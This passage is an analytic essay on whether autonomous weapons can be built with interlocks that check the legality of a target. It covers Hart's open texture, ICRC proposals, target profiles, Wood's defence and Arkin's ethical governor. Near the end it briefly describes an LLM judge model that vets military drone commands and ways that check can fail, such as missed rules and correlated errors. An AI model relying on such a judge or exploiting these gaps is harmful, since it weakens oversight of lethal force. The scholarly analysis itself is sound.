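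Maya Brehm argues in *Targeting people* (2019) that detecting a firearm would not justify treating the person who holds it as a target, even in combination with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. She wrote the policy note for Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises new weapons. She compares the use of such profiles to "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men whose behaviour fits a pattern associated with terrorism but whose identities the operators do not know. Critics objected that the patterns did not match the legal categories, even though humans took part in every strike. Brehm also warns that such patterns can leave civilian men of military age with less protection than other civilians.

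Intent matters for nuclear weapons too, but an authorised person communicates it by entering the unique signal. This works because the sender cooperates. The thief at the base has no reason to reveal his motive, and most civilians have no way to signal their status. Uniforms help identify fighters, but many fighters in current wars don't wear them.

### Terms with an open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why legislators cannot settle every case in advance. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart says general terms such as "vehicle" have an open texture, meaning that they clearly apply in some cases but there are always others about which people could reasonably disagree.

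Hart traces the problem to legislators' human inability to foresee every combination of facts, which also leaves their aims partly unsettled. When they banned cars from a park, they decided that quiet there was worth excluding them. They never considered whether it was also worth more than children's enjoyment of toy cars, so someone has to decide that when the first toy car arrives. Rules of interpretation can reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, because they also use general terms.

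Legislators could try to avoid the choice by treating certain features of the plain case, such as four wheels and a motor, as necessary and sufficient. This version of the rule would ban the toy car and allow motorcycles. Hart objects that such legislators settle "in the dark" issues that people can reasonably settle only when they arise. Engineers who write the condition for an interlock are in the same position, because they must finish it before the weapon encounters its first target.

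*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes many provisions of the law of targeting as "open-textured and highly context-dependent". One such term is "definite military advantage". The ICRC notes that the advantage from destroying identical objects changes with the wider military situation. In one of its examples, a force sends loitering weapons against enemy radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system. The commander may then judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. The advantage of destroying a particular radar therefore depends partly on the plan for that attack, which the weapon's sensors cannot measure.

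Whether a precaution is "feasible" depends on facts even further from the target. The law defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC argues that if an autonomous weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, and another weapon would leave time to intervene or to warn civilians, the law may require the commander to choose the other weapon. The legality of a strike can therefore depend on which other weapons were available at the time.

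Sharkey and Suchman draw a related distinction between an easy and a hard problem of proportionality. The easy problem is choosing a munition that will limit the damage around a given target. The hard problem is deciding whether to use force there at all, given the likely civilian deaths and the expected military advantage. The range of relevant questions is open-ended. A commander might have to ask, for example, whether the strike would turn the local population against his own side.

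Hart's critic Lon Fuller argued that a rule can be hard to apply even when its wording clearly covers the case, an argument Schauer (2008) discusses in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. Everyone would call the truck a vehicle, but it is doubtful whether the rule should keep it out. He concluded that nobody can apply a rule without considering its purpose. A target profile for tanks faces a similar difficulty with an old tank on a plinth outside an enemy barracks.

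Hart gives only limited support to scepticism about rules. Schauer explains that Hart devised the park example to answer legal theorists who, Hart thought, exaggerated the uncertainty of law. Hart also insists that general terms would be useless without plain cases. Open texture is a good reason to doubt that any fixed condition will give the right answer in every future case, but a narrow condition might still be right in some.

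The word "credible", which the nuclear safety criteria apply to accidents, is also open-textured, but engineers and reviewers can argue about it for months while they design and assess the weapon, and the strong link never has to apply it.

### Status that changes within seconds

The ICRC warns that the movements of a soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands could look similar, as sensor data, to those of a soldier about to lift his rifle to his shoulder and fire. Yet the first soldier has just gained protection, while the second remains a lawful target. The behaviour of wounded soldiers can be as hard to interpret, since they may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently because of pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to surrender and get medical care.

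Armies do not agree on a signal for surrender. Belgium, France and several other states treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada are among those that treat it as a request to negotiate.

The status of objects also changes. A civilian truck that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while the army uses it that way.

An interlock that checks its condition at the moment of release has fresher data than a commander who activated the weapon an hour earlier, so rapid change alone is not an argument against machines. But the commander has to make the legal assessment at activation, when the ICRC considers the attack to begin. The ICRC holds that users must assess every strike the weapon could make, whatever might trigger it, throughout the area and period of operation, and allow for changes they can reasonably foresee.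 The longer the weapon operates, the more likely it is that something will invalidate the assessment. An interlock could compensate for this only if it could detect the relevant changes, such as a surrender or the truck's return to civilian use. Detecting them would require the same facts and definitions that are already missing.

A nuclear weapon's safety devices can lock or fail permanently because they should always prevent detonation before authorised use. An interlock that depends on whether a target is lawful cannot work this way. An army may requisition a civilian truck, return it and requisition it again, so the correct output can change in either direction at any moment.

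### An enemy who shapes the sensor data

Suchman points out that opponents in combat try hard to discover and defeat any assumptions about how they will behave. Automation has succeeded mostly where nobody does this, such as on assembly lines. She and Sharkey had earlier observed that British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. Armies have more resources and stronger reasons to defeat such systems. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and other countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

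Imitating a protected person or object is a particularly effective countermeasure. Suppose a weapon deactivates itself when it detects an ambulance. Once the enemy learns this, it can paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. The law forbids such misuse of the emblem, but the weapon cannot distinguish lawful use from misuse. If its designers make it ignore the emblem, it will attack real ambulances. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Richard Moyes, warns that automatic recognition could put the status of the emblems themselves at risk.

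In the ambulance example, deception stops the weapon from firing, but deception can also attract fire. The Harpy attacks the source of a hostile radar signal, so anyone who places a suitable transmitter on a school roof can influence where it strikes.

Nuclear safety engineers can leave their signal patterns unclassified because accidents do not adapt to them. An army that published its target profiles would show the enemy what to imitate. Guards and codes restrict access to nuclear weapons, but an army has no comparable way to control who walks or drives in front of a weapon's sensors.

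### The ICRC's position

The ICRC was more tentative in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), its report on an expert meeting it convened that year. Participants broadly recognised that it would be extremely hard to program the qualitative judgements that the law requires. Some argued that a weapon could nevertheless comply when it performed a simple task in a predictable environment. Others doubted that armed forces would keep the weapons within those limits.

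The ICRC now wants states to write such limits into a treaty. In its position paper, it calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It compares using a weapon that cannot be explained to firing blind, and considers weapons that continue to learn after activation particularly dangerous.

The treaty would allow all other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars. Their contribution to the enemy's war effort depends less on circumstances, and they are easier to recognise. A weapon that responds to the sound, shape and movement of a particular type of submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one designed to target the utility trucks enemy soldiers use could easily attack similar trucks full of fleeing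 civilians.

In Hart's terms, the proposal restricts autonomous weapons to the plain cases. Being "military by nature" is still not sufficient for a lawful attack, because an attack on a tank must also meet the law's other requirements, and the crew may be trying to surrender. The ICRC therefore also wants limits on the duration, area and scale of each operation, and on use wherever civilians or civilian objects are present. People would have to supervise the weapon and be able to deactivate it in time. These limits make the surroundings more predictable, so the user's assessment is more likely to remain valid. They resemble what Suchman means by stabilising an environment, although a battlefield is much harder to stabilise than the inside of a warhead.

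The ICRC argues that its proposal largely follows present practice. Armed forces already use most autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually under human supervision and away from civilians. But the ICRC also sees a trend towards more kinds of targets and looser conditions of use. Its main precedent is landmines. In 1996 states agreed to rules on fencing, monitoring and limiting the active life of mines. A year later, most of them judged these rules inadequate for anti-personnel mines and adopted a treaty banning them.

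The ICRC also holds that commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgment to a machine. This part of its position does not depend on measurement. *Double Elevation*, a work of legal scholarship, similarly calls for a law of war "irreducible to algorithm". Someone could accept all four arguments about what a device can check and still think the law allows delegation.

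### Target profiles as approximations

Moyes calls the target profile "always only an approximation of intent", because designers can describe their intended target only in terms that the sensors measure. An anti-personnel mine is meant to explode under enemy soldiers, but if its only sensor is a pressure plate, the target profile may be "a weight greater than 10 kilograms", which also fits civilians, larger animals and vehicles. A threshold of 150 kilograms makes an anti-vehicle mine more selective, but a school bus still exceeds it.

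The profile is only an approximation, so it can match things nobody meant to attack and exclude some intended targets. A narrower profile produces fewer false matches but usually lets more intended targets escape.

The approximation also limits what a commander can know. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. Suppose an area contains 5 military and 15 civilian vehicles, and the weapon strikes the first running engine it detects. If each vehicle is equally likely to be detected first, the chance of hitting a military one is 25 per cent. A commander who believes the weapon attacks only armoured vehicles would put that chance at 100 per cent. Tests on armoured vehicles alone would not reveal the mistake. Moyes adds that when designers build a target profile by machine learning, people may be unable to work out what else fits it.

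A designer might try to correct the profile by adding interlocks, which are exceptions that make the weapon attack x unless y or z is nearby. Moyes is wary of them because a list of exceptions protects only what designers have thought to describe, which erodes the legal presumption of civilian status. An exception for ambulances, for example, could miss some of them, because many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances and their markings may be hard to see. Commanders might also rely on the exceptions to use the weapon where they would otherwise have held back, so total harm to civilians could rise even if each exception worked as designed.

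He is more comfortable with a ship's missile-defence gun that stops firing when radar shows an aircraft about to cross its line of fire. Few kinds of protected object are likely to appear there, and each has a recognisable signature. Even so, he suggests that operators should not count on such a feature when estimating the civilian harm an attack may cause. On this approach, an interlock adds protection in attacks that would be lawful without it, and never makes an otherwise unlawful attack acceptable.

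### Human error and defensive weapons

Sharkey and Suchman acknowledge that people often misjudge whether a target is lawful. They would respond by studying the conditions under which soldiers' legal and ethical reasoning breaks down, and by improving training, monitoring and accountability. Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues, including Sharkey and Suchman, add in the report *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2018) that it can be extremely difficult for people to distinguish civilians from combatants when an enemy ignores the rules. Suchman argues that automation has made the task harder by leaving less time to assess a situation.

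The critics also see uses for interlocks. If a user cannot intervene after launch, the ICRC wants the weapon to have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, with a backup that deactivates it. But the ICRC denies that such features are enough to meet a commander's duty to take precautions.

Amoroso and colleagues accept some weapons that select targets without human intervention, such as Germany's MANTIS, which shoots down incoming shells and missiles. They require that the weapon stay on a fixed base in uncluttered surroundings, that people monitor it and can shut it down quickly, and that its design make it impossible to direct at people or at anything with people inside. An incoming shell cannot be a civilian or surrender, so most of the difficulties in judging whether a target is lawful do not arise. Amoroso and colleagues would object if someone connected MANTIS to a system that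 located the attackers and fired back at them automatically.

A weapon with an inadequate definition of a civilian might still make fewer mistakes than frightened or exhausted soldiers. The four arguments do not rule this out, because they concern whether a device can check the legal condition, not how often it makes mistakes. Sharkey and Suchman reply that people must remain responsible for decisions to use violence against other people. Wood, by contrast, argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand what the principle of distinction requires.

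## The view that many lawful targets can be recognised by machine

Nathan Wood's defence of autonomous weapons starts from the fact that rifles, grenades and artillery shells cannot tell soldiers from civilians either. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, he argues that the law of armed conflict imposes duties on the people who use weapons, and that those people must direct each attack at a lawful target. He concludes that commanders should ask what a particular weapon does reliably, what it does badly, and whether its weaknesses matter where they plan to use it. In his view, it makes little sense to ask whether autonomous weapons in general can comply with the law.

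A weapon has an easier task if it looks only for tanks and the commander sends it only where nothing else resembles one. Sharkey's objection that nobody can write down what makes someone a civilian then matters less. Between 2007 and 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his laboratory developed a more ambitious system, an "ethical governor" that would store the law's prohibitions inside the weapon and stop it from firing when one applied.

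### Object recognition between regular forces

Wood divides wars according to how easily attackers can recognise fighters. He borrows the legal terms for wars between states and civil wars, but admits that they don't match his division exactly. When regular armies fight each other, soldiers wear uniforms and each side tries to destroy the other's equipment. Distinction then often depends on a question such as "Is this a tank?" Anti-radiation missiles make this kind of identification with a receiver that detects the radio signals of radars, which the missiles then home in on. Some anti-tank weapons use high-frequency radar, and others detect the sound of engines or vibrations in the ground. Missile-defence systems select targets by speed and heading.

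Some of these targets have few civilian lookalikes. Wood points out that military aircraft fly far faster than airliners, that nobody could reasonably mistake a warship for a civilian vessel, and that the targets of missile-defence systems can only be hostile. The last point holds only if the system recognises missiles correctly. In 2003, US Patriot batteries mistook friendly aircraft for missiles and shot them down. Wood also mentions the electronic tags used to identify military aircraft as friend or foe. A tag can confirm a friend, but an aircraft that does not reply could be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken transponder.

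Engineers can write a readable rule about speed, heading or radio frequency, so an interlock could apply one. Wood holds that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform about as well as a soldier in a similar situation, but they would normally do this with a learned component, and nobody can read the condition it applies. His examples of physical signatures therefore answer the claim about interlocks better than his example of uniforms does.

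### What a radar signal settles

Of all these targets, a military radar comes closest to having a physical specification. It transmits pulses of a particular frequency, length and spacing, and its beam often sweeps the sky in a regular pattern. An engineer could write this condition for an anti-radiation weapon:

C(s) = the pulses match a listed type of enemy radar AND the source is inside the assigned area AND the time is within the assigned period

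A device can check all three parts. When C is true, a transmitter with the listed waveform is operating at roughly the measured position. If only the enemy's air defences use that type of radar, the source is very probably a military objective by nature. This is much stronger evidence than a picture of a man at a crossroads. But the enemy chose the signal for its own purposes and can change it, copy it onto a decoy or switch it off. The designers of a nuclear weapon, by contrast, control both ends of the unique signal.

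The legal test also asks questions that the signal does not answer:

| Question | What the signal contributes |
|---|---|
| Is a radar of the listed type operating? | A strong answer, apart from decoys and faults |
| Does it serve the enemy's forces? | An answer only if nobody else uses that type |
| Would destroying it now give a definite military advantage? | Evidence that it is in use; the rest depends on the attacker's plans |
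| Are civilians close enough to be hurt? | Nothing |
| Has the crew surrendered? | Nothing, as long as the radar keeps transmitting |

A radar transmits the same pulses on a bare hilltop as beside an apartment block. The weapon's receiver therefore cannot determine how many people the warhead would kill, a figure that proportionality requires.

Another difficulty is dual use, since a long-range surveillance radar may guide fighters and airliners at the same time. Its military use can make it a military objective, but the attacker must then take into account any civilian deaths that losing air traffic control is likely to cause. Wood accepts that anti-radiation missiles may also home in on purely civilian radar stations.

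The crew may also surrender without changing the signal, for example by walking out with their hands up and leaving the radar running. A soldier watching the site would see them, but the missile's receiver would detect the same pulses as before. If the crew switch the radar off first, it no longer matches C. However, crews also do this to escape missiles, and some missiles respond by flying on to the last known position. In an endnote, Wood describes the challenges presented by surrendering vehicle crews as "not insurmountable".

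People can answer several of these questions before launch. Reconnaissance may show that the enemy's radars stand in open country, and intelligence may show that no civilian operator uses the same type. Given those facts, C is close to a sufficient condition. It is closer still far out at sea, where a warship's radar has few civilians around it. People must establish these facts themselves, because the device can check only whether C is met.

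### Tanks and construction vehicles

Wood similarly concedes that an anti-tank weapon that reacts to sound or ground vibration may attack heavy construction or farm machinery. He argues that this does not make the weapon unlawful, though it may make some uses of it unlawful.

The share of a weapon's matches that are tanks depends on what is in the area, even when the weapon itself stays the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that a weapon reacts to 99 per cent of tanks and 1 per cent of construction vehicles. In an area with ten tanks and no construction vehicles, every match is a tank. If the area also contains 100 construction vehicles, the weapon will on average react to 9.9 tanks and one construction vehicle, so about 91 per cent of its matches are tanks. If nine of the tanks then leave, only about half of its matches are tanks.

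Wood holds the commander responsible for knowing this. A reliable weapon's mistakes are also fairly predictable, and a commander can estimate them from what is in the area. Even if he expects some mistakes, the attack may be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is critical, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

This is a reasonable account of what the law permits, but it does not provide an interlock. A bulldozer driver can die even though the sensor, the software and the commander all did what they should, and in that case the safety property for targeting fails.

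Lawful targets can also lack a military signature. Wood notes that both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and transport assault troops. An army that regularly does this has to mark the vehicles, but their use still makes identification harder for people and machines. A weapon that attacks only armour would spare every civilian vehicle, including those in military use, which protects civilians but gives up some military advantage.

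### Surrender and the wounded

Wood argues that the enemy doesn't have to guess whether a soldier is surrendering, because Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to do so. This is a reply to the common criticism that a machine would have to read a soldier's mind to know that he was giving up. An ICRC commentary on the treaty lists recognised ways of surrendering, such as laying down one's arms and raising one's hands, showing a white flag or calling out. An aircraft's crew can waggle its wings, and a ship's crew can lower its flag. A soldier who shouts "I surrender" while continuing to shoot gains no protection.

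Wood concludes that machines can reliably recognise such patterns. He cites existing South Korean sentry systems that, according to press and policy reports, can call on people to surrender and recognise several signs of surrender. He gives no error rates for them. Software developers would also have to settle the disagreement among armies about the white flag, and a soldier putting down his rifle can at first look like one about to raise it. A sentry gun may be able to wait until the gesture is complete, but a missile in its last second of flight cannot.

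Distance makes the problem worse. Wood acknowledges that visual signals are often out of date when aircraft and ships fight beyond the horizon, and suggests that crews can surrender over open radio channels instead. This helps only if someone on the attacking side is listening and can still call off the weapon.

For wounded soldiers, Wood relies on the Rendulic rule, under which a court judges a military decision by the information reasonably available at the time. The rule is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose retreating troops devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944. He wrongly believed that Soviet forces were close behind him. A US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the danger had appeared real from what he knew. By the same reasoning, the law does not require a pilot to notice a wound that only an infantryman in the trench could see.

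The rule helps the case for machine recognition in one respect, because it makes the lawfulness of a decision depend on the available evidence, and evidence is all that any device has. But someone still has to judge what information was "reasonably available", which includes information that the attacker could have obtained but did not.

Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, said at the ICRC's 2014 expert meeting that the feasibility of a precaution depends on what the people using the machine could do, not on the options available to the machine. Otherwise an army could reduce its duties by buying weapons with worse sensors. A commander with a surveillance drone over the target cannot ignore its pictures just because the missile carries only a radio receiver.

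Sassòli also set a stricter condition than Wood does. He said that no one may deploy an autonomous weapon, even against declared hostile forces in intense fighting, unless it can sense who is surrendering or otherwise hors de combat. Wood accepts that autonomous weapons arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are hors de combat, because the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. But he thinks a commander could instead limit the weapon to single strikes, so that it cannot go on to kill people it has wounded.

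### Fighters without uniforms

In civil wars and insurgencies, fighters and civilians may wear the same clothes and carry the same guns. Wood agrees that it is practically impossible for a machine to tell them apart when nobody is fighting, and adds that human soldiers have the same difficulty. He proposes treating everyone without a uniform or emblem as a civilian until they take a direct part in hostilities.

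The weapon would then need to recognise only the most visible kinds of participation. Wood suggests that it check whether a person is armed and whether he is using the weapon in a way that makes him a lawful target, for instance by pointing it at friendly troops or protected people. He doesn't claim that these two checks cover everything that legally counts as participation. The weapon would often fail to recognise lookouts, people who lay roadside bombs, and full-time fighters of organised armed groups who are not visibly fighting, even though the law permits attacks on those fighters at any time.

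This rule is meant to give a sufficient condition for a lawful target, and it excludes many lawful targets. Wood thinks such a rule is unlikely to lead to attacks on protected people, but the condition is not strictly sufficient. In a collapsed state, many civilians carry guns for protection, and a shopkeeper may aim at approaching soldiers because he thinks they are robbers. He makes the same gesture as a fighter, although he may not be acting to help one side of the war against the other. Recognition also depends on a camera and learned software, since no simple signal distinguishes a rifle from a long tool.

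### Mistakes the commander expects

Wood uses that kind of error to test his own position. He returns to his hypothetical command centre, which has five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building, but the attacker can now use a small armed drone instead. The drone is highly reliable at recognising uniforms and moderately reliable at recognising carried weapons. The attacker expects it to kill all the soldiers, and also three to five civilians because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

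Wood argues that the law would require the attacker to use the drone, unless there were an overriding military reason to save it for another mission. Attackers must choose the means that minimise civilian harm, and the drone is expected to kill fewer civilians.

One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaners because they are near a lawful target, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood replies that the commander directs both weapons at the command centre and expects civilian deaths from both. He argues that the drone is not an agent and only carries out a process the commander started, so it cannot make anyone the object of an attack in the legal sense. Wood notes that some scholars and the International Criminal Court would say that even the bombing breaches the principle of distinction when it is certain to kill the civilians. He rejects that view because it would let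 a defender protect any headquarters by filling it with hostages.

A problem with Wood's reply is that if each mistaken shot counts as incidental harm, the principle of distinction puts little limit on how often the drone's software may be wrong once it is inside a lawful target. The limits would come almost entirely from proportionality and precautions. A soldier who knew that he often mistook mops for rifles would have to look again before shooting, because Article 50 requires him to treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian. On Wood's account, the commander can settle the matter for the whole building when he launches the drone.

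The example is also a problem for supporters of strict interlocks. An interlock that guaranteed the drone would never shoot a civilian might have to ground it, and the commander might then drop the bomb instead. The bomb has no recognition software to fail, but it would kill more civilians.

Wood gives a similar answer to the charge that autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable. Some scholars who make this charge define such weapons as systems that keep learning, which excludes most of the weapons he has in mind. He argues that software with a random element is still not totally unpredictable, and that people can narrow its behaviour through the design, the choice of explosive and the limits they set for the mission. The weapon must be predictable enough for the particular task, so a less predictable one will have fewer lawful uses. Testing therefore matters a great deal, because a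 commander can allow for a weakness only if someone has found it.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the US Army Research Office, describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" for a robot. Its central part is a governor, which he named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, much as an interlock would.

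Arkin's laboratory wrote the law of war and the rules of engagement as a set of constraints. Rules of engagement are a force's own instructions about when its members may or must use force. Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation, and has a plain-language description for the operator and a logical form for the machine. One prohibition protects cultural property:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

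If both parts are true, the robot may not fire. The laws of war go into a long-term store, and changing them requires two-key permission. The rules for a particular mission go into a short-term store.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, set out the procedure. It runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military necessity exists and someone has accepted responsibility. Whenever the robot proposes to fire, the governor takes these steps:

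1. It checks that the target is "sufficiently discriminated", meaning that the robot has identified it with enough certainty.
2. It checks every active prohibition. If even one applies, the robot must not fire.
3. It checks every active obligation. If none applies, the robot must not fire, even though no prohibition stands in the way.
4. It searches for a weapon and a firing position that would destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians. If there are none, the robot must not fire.

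Write D for "the target is sufficiently discriminated", F₁, F₂ and so on for the prohibitions, and O₁, O₂ and so on for the obligations. The rule is then:

engage = D AND NOT (F₁ OR F₂ OR …) AND (O₁ OR O₂ OR …) AND proportionate

The obligations come from the rules of engagement, for example "Enemy convoys must be engaged". A robot with no obligations would never fire. When the governor blocks an action, it reports the constraint responsible to the operator and the robot's planning software. If a previously identified target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner.

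This logic is readable and repeatable, so it meets the definition of a deterministic interlock, apart from the question of where its inputs come from.

### What the governor takes as given

The governor works on statements such as "the target is within the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". A separate module produces them from sensor data, mission information and outside intelligence, and the governor has no means of checking them against the world. Its main inputs are:

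- the class of the target, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a number for how certain the robot is
- the level of certainty the robot needs before it may fire, which people set before the mission
- the location of hospitals, cultural sites and other protected places
- whether a target has surrendered or is wounded
- the military importance of the target
- the number of people and buildings that each weapon would hit

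The first two inputs determine D, so the governor has the same weakness as an interlock that relies on a classifier's score. If the robot wrongly classifies a farmer as a combatant with certainty, D is true and the rest of the logic proceeds on that basis.

Arkin and his co-authors acknowledge that they assume accurate discrimination, which they described in 2012 as "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected machines to overtake people eventually because of faster processing, a wider range of sensors and data from many viewpoints at once. Machine vision has advanced a great deal since then, but the governor still depends on whichever recognition system supplies D. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats how to ensure that the governor classifies a situation correctly before it applies the coded rules as the central question about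 it. The work also notes that machines already classify better than most experts in some areas of medicine, such as radiology.

Missing information can also make the governor more likely to allow firing. The cultural property rule blocks an attack only if the robot has the statement that a landmark is nearby. If the map leaves out a small shrine and the sensors miss it, the statement never appears and the prohibition does not apply. The designers could avoid this by requiring positive evidence that no protected site is near, but the robot would then need to recognise every kind of protected site. By contrast, if the evidence required for D or for an obligation is missing, the robot does not fire.

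The fourth step needs a numerical scale for proportionality. The prototype ranked targets from 1 to 5 by military necessity, and a table set how much collateral damage each rank could justify. The table allowed no damage at rank 1, a low level at rank 2, a medium level at ranks 3 and 4, and a high level at rank 5. The designers called these values purely hypothetical. The table forbade nothing at rank 5, so only the separate prohibitions could stop an attack on such a target because of the harm it would do.

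Sassòli would welcome an agreed formula for proportionality, because he thinks the law calls for an objective assessment of facts. But he told the ICRC meeting that military advantage is the hardest part for a machine to assess, because it changes with the commander's plans and the course of the fighting. He considered this the most serious legal argument against leaving a weapon fully autonomous for long. In the prototype, people supplied the rank in advance, so the robot did not have to work out the advantage.

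### Tests in a simulator

Arkin's team built the governor and ran it in MissionLab, the laboratory's robot simulator, on an imaginary fixed-wing drone armed with missiles and guided bombs. In one test, the drone detected enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral inside an area where it had permission to attack. When its control software proposed to fire, the governor blocked the attack because the soldiers were in a cemetery, which counted as a cultural landmark.

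In another test, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition applied to the convoy itself, and there was an obligation to engage convoys. The governor then searched for the least harmful attack. It rejected positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments, and chose one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

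These tests show that the logic can block an attack and choose between firing positions as its designers intended. They did not test recognition, because the drone had already identified the enemy forces when the scenarios started. Arkin's team also used the simulator to demonstrate software that advised operators about their responsibility before a mission, and a model of guilt that changed the robot's later behaviour. Arkin told the ICRC meeting in 2014 that the work was "baby-steps" and far from a solution that an army could use in the field.

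### Human conduct as the standard

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin proposes comparing robots' conduct in battle with that of soldiers. He does not think a robot could behave perfectly, but he argues that if robots obey the law more often than soldiers do in comparable circumstances, using them would save civilian lives despite their mistakes.

His evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 survey of US soldiers and Marines in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, either hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

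A robot has no anger and no comrades to avenge. It doesn't need to protect itself, so when it is unsure it can hold its fire, or risk being destroyed by moving closer for a better look. Arkin adds that people under stress can distort new information to fit what they already expect. He believes this contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The Iraq figures concern misconduct and attitudes, not how often soldiers who are trying to obey the law shoot the wrong person. A governor could remove deliberate violations and still leave a robot that misidentifies more civilians than a soldier would. Arkin himself lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain. The robot's freedom to hold fire is a stronger argument, because a commander can require more certainty before a machine fires if he is willing to lose it. But this works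 only if the machine's certainty falls when it is likely to be wrong.

The comparison with soldiers also gives a different kind of assurance from an interlock, which has to assess one target at a time. "Fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers" is a claim about many engagements, and researchers would have to compare soldiers and robots under similar conditions to support it. Sassòli accepts the average soldier as the benchmark but thinks the comparison must apply to every attack, so that the weapon can signal when a person should carry out the attack instead.

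As part of the same project, Arkin's group surveyed roboticists, policymakers, military personnel and the general public online. Sixty-six per cent of respondents favoured higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59 per cent thought that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an unethical order. The typical respondent was a young, highly educated man from the United States or Western Europe, so the figures may not represent wider opinion.

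At the ICRC meeting, Arkin said that robots could eventually outperform soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily". He opposed an outright ban as premature but supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards.

### Machine-readable rules since Arkin

Much of the later work has moved away from weapons. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces a line of work from Arkin's governor to Alan Winfield's "consequence engine", which simulates the likely results of a robot's possible actions before it chooses one, and to methods by Louise Dennis and others for formally verifying such ethical decisions. Recent designs combine learned assessments of risk with written rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies written social, legal and ethical rules to autonomous systems while they are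 running. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) cites work from 2025 that translates legal texts into defeasible rules, which exceptions can override. Such rules suit the law of targeting better than a flat list of prohibitions, since a civilian loses protection by fighting and regains it by stopping, but someone must still establish whether the exception applies.

*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for military missions in which a language model directs simulated drones and ground vehicles around a checkpoint. When a command arrives, the system retrieves the three written rules closest to it in wording and gives them to the model along with data on the vehicles. A second "judge" model then checks the decision against the rules. Gemma-2B, the best of the four language models tested,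 succeeded in every trial, with a delay of about four seconds.

The trials included requests that broke the rules, so they are some evidence that the system can catch a bad command. But the lookup could miss a relevant prohibition if its wording differs from the command's. The judge is also the same language model with different instructions, so its errors may not be independent. The rules also rely on something else to recognise the target. Solanki and colleagues give the example of a policy that requires at least two sensors to verify a vehicle before any engagement. The language model can check that two sensors have reported, but not whether their reports are correct.

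Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a "legal interlock" that would check an autonomous system's actions against rules of engagement and mission plans before it acts. A planner would write an ordinary military order and attach deterministic rules to its paragraphs, each stating a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice required. Some kinds of attack would have to pass several officers' separate interlocks. A chip inside the vehicle would apply the most urgent rules even without a radio link, and the mission's authority would expire at limits set in advance.

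Blycha and colleagues use a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains as their worked example and leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Their military rules would set the area, the period and the classes of target for each mission. A chip can check the area and the period, but checking the class of target requires the same ability to recognise targets that Arkin assumed when he designed his governor.

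## The view that an interlock need only enforce commanders' limits

Sharkey thinks a weapon cannot judge whether a target is lawful, and Arkin tried to design one that could. Many military lawyers consider the question misplaced, because the law does not require a weapon to judge anything. They think a commander decides whether an attack is lawful, and that an interlock only has to keep the weapon within the limits of that decision.

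### Duties that fall on people

The US Law of War Manual takes this position in its section on autonomy. According to the manual, the rules on distinction and proportionality place obligations on people, and a weapon cannot have obligations because it is an object. The law therefore doesn't require a weapon to determine whether its target is a military objective, even if its sensors and software can establish some facts about the target. The person using the weapon must still refrain from attacking if they expect excessive civilian harm, and must take feasible precautions, which may matter more as the weapon becomes more autonomous. The manual's examples of precautions are monitoring the weapon while it operates and building in a mechanism that deactivates it after a certain time.

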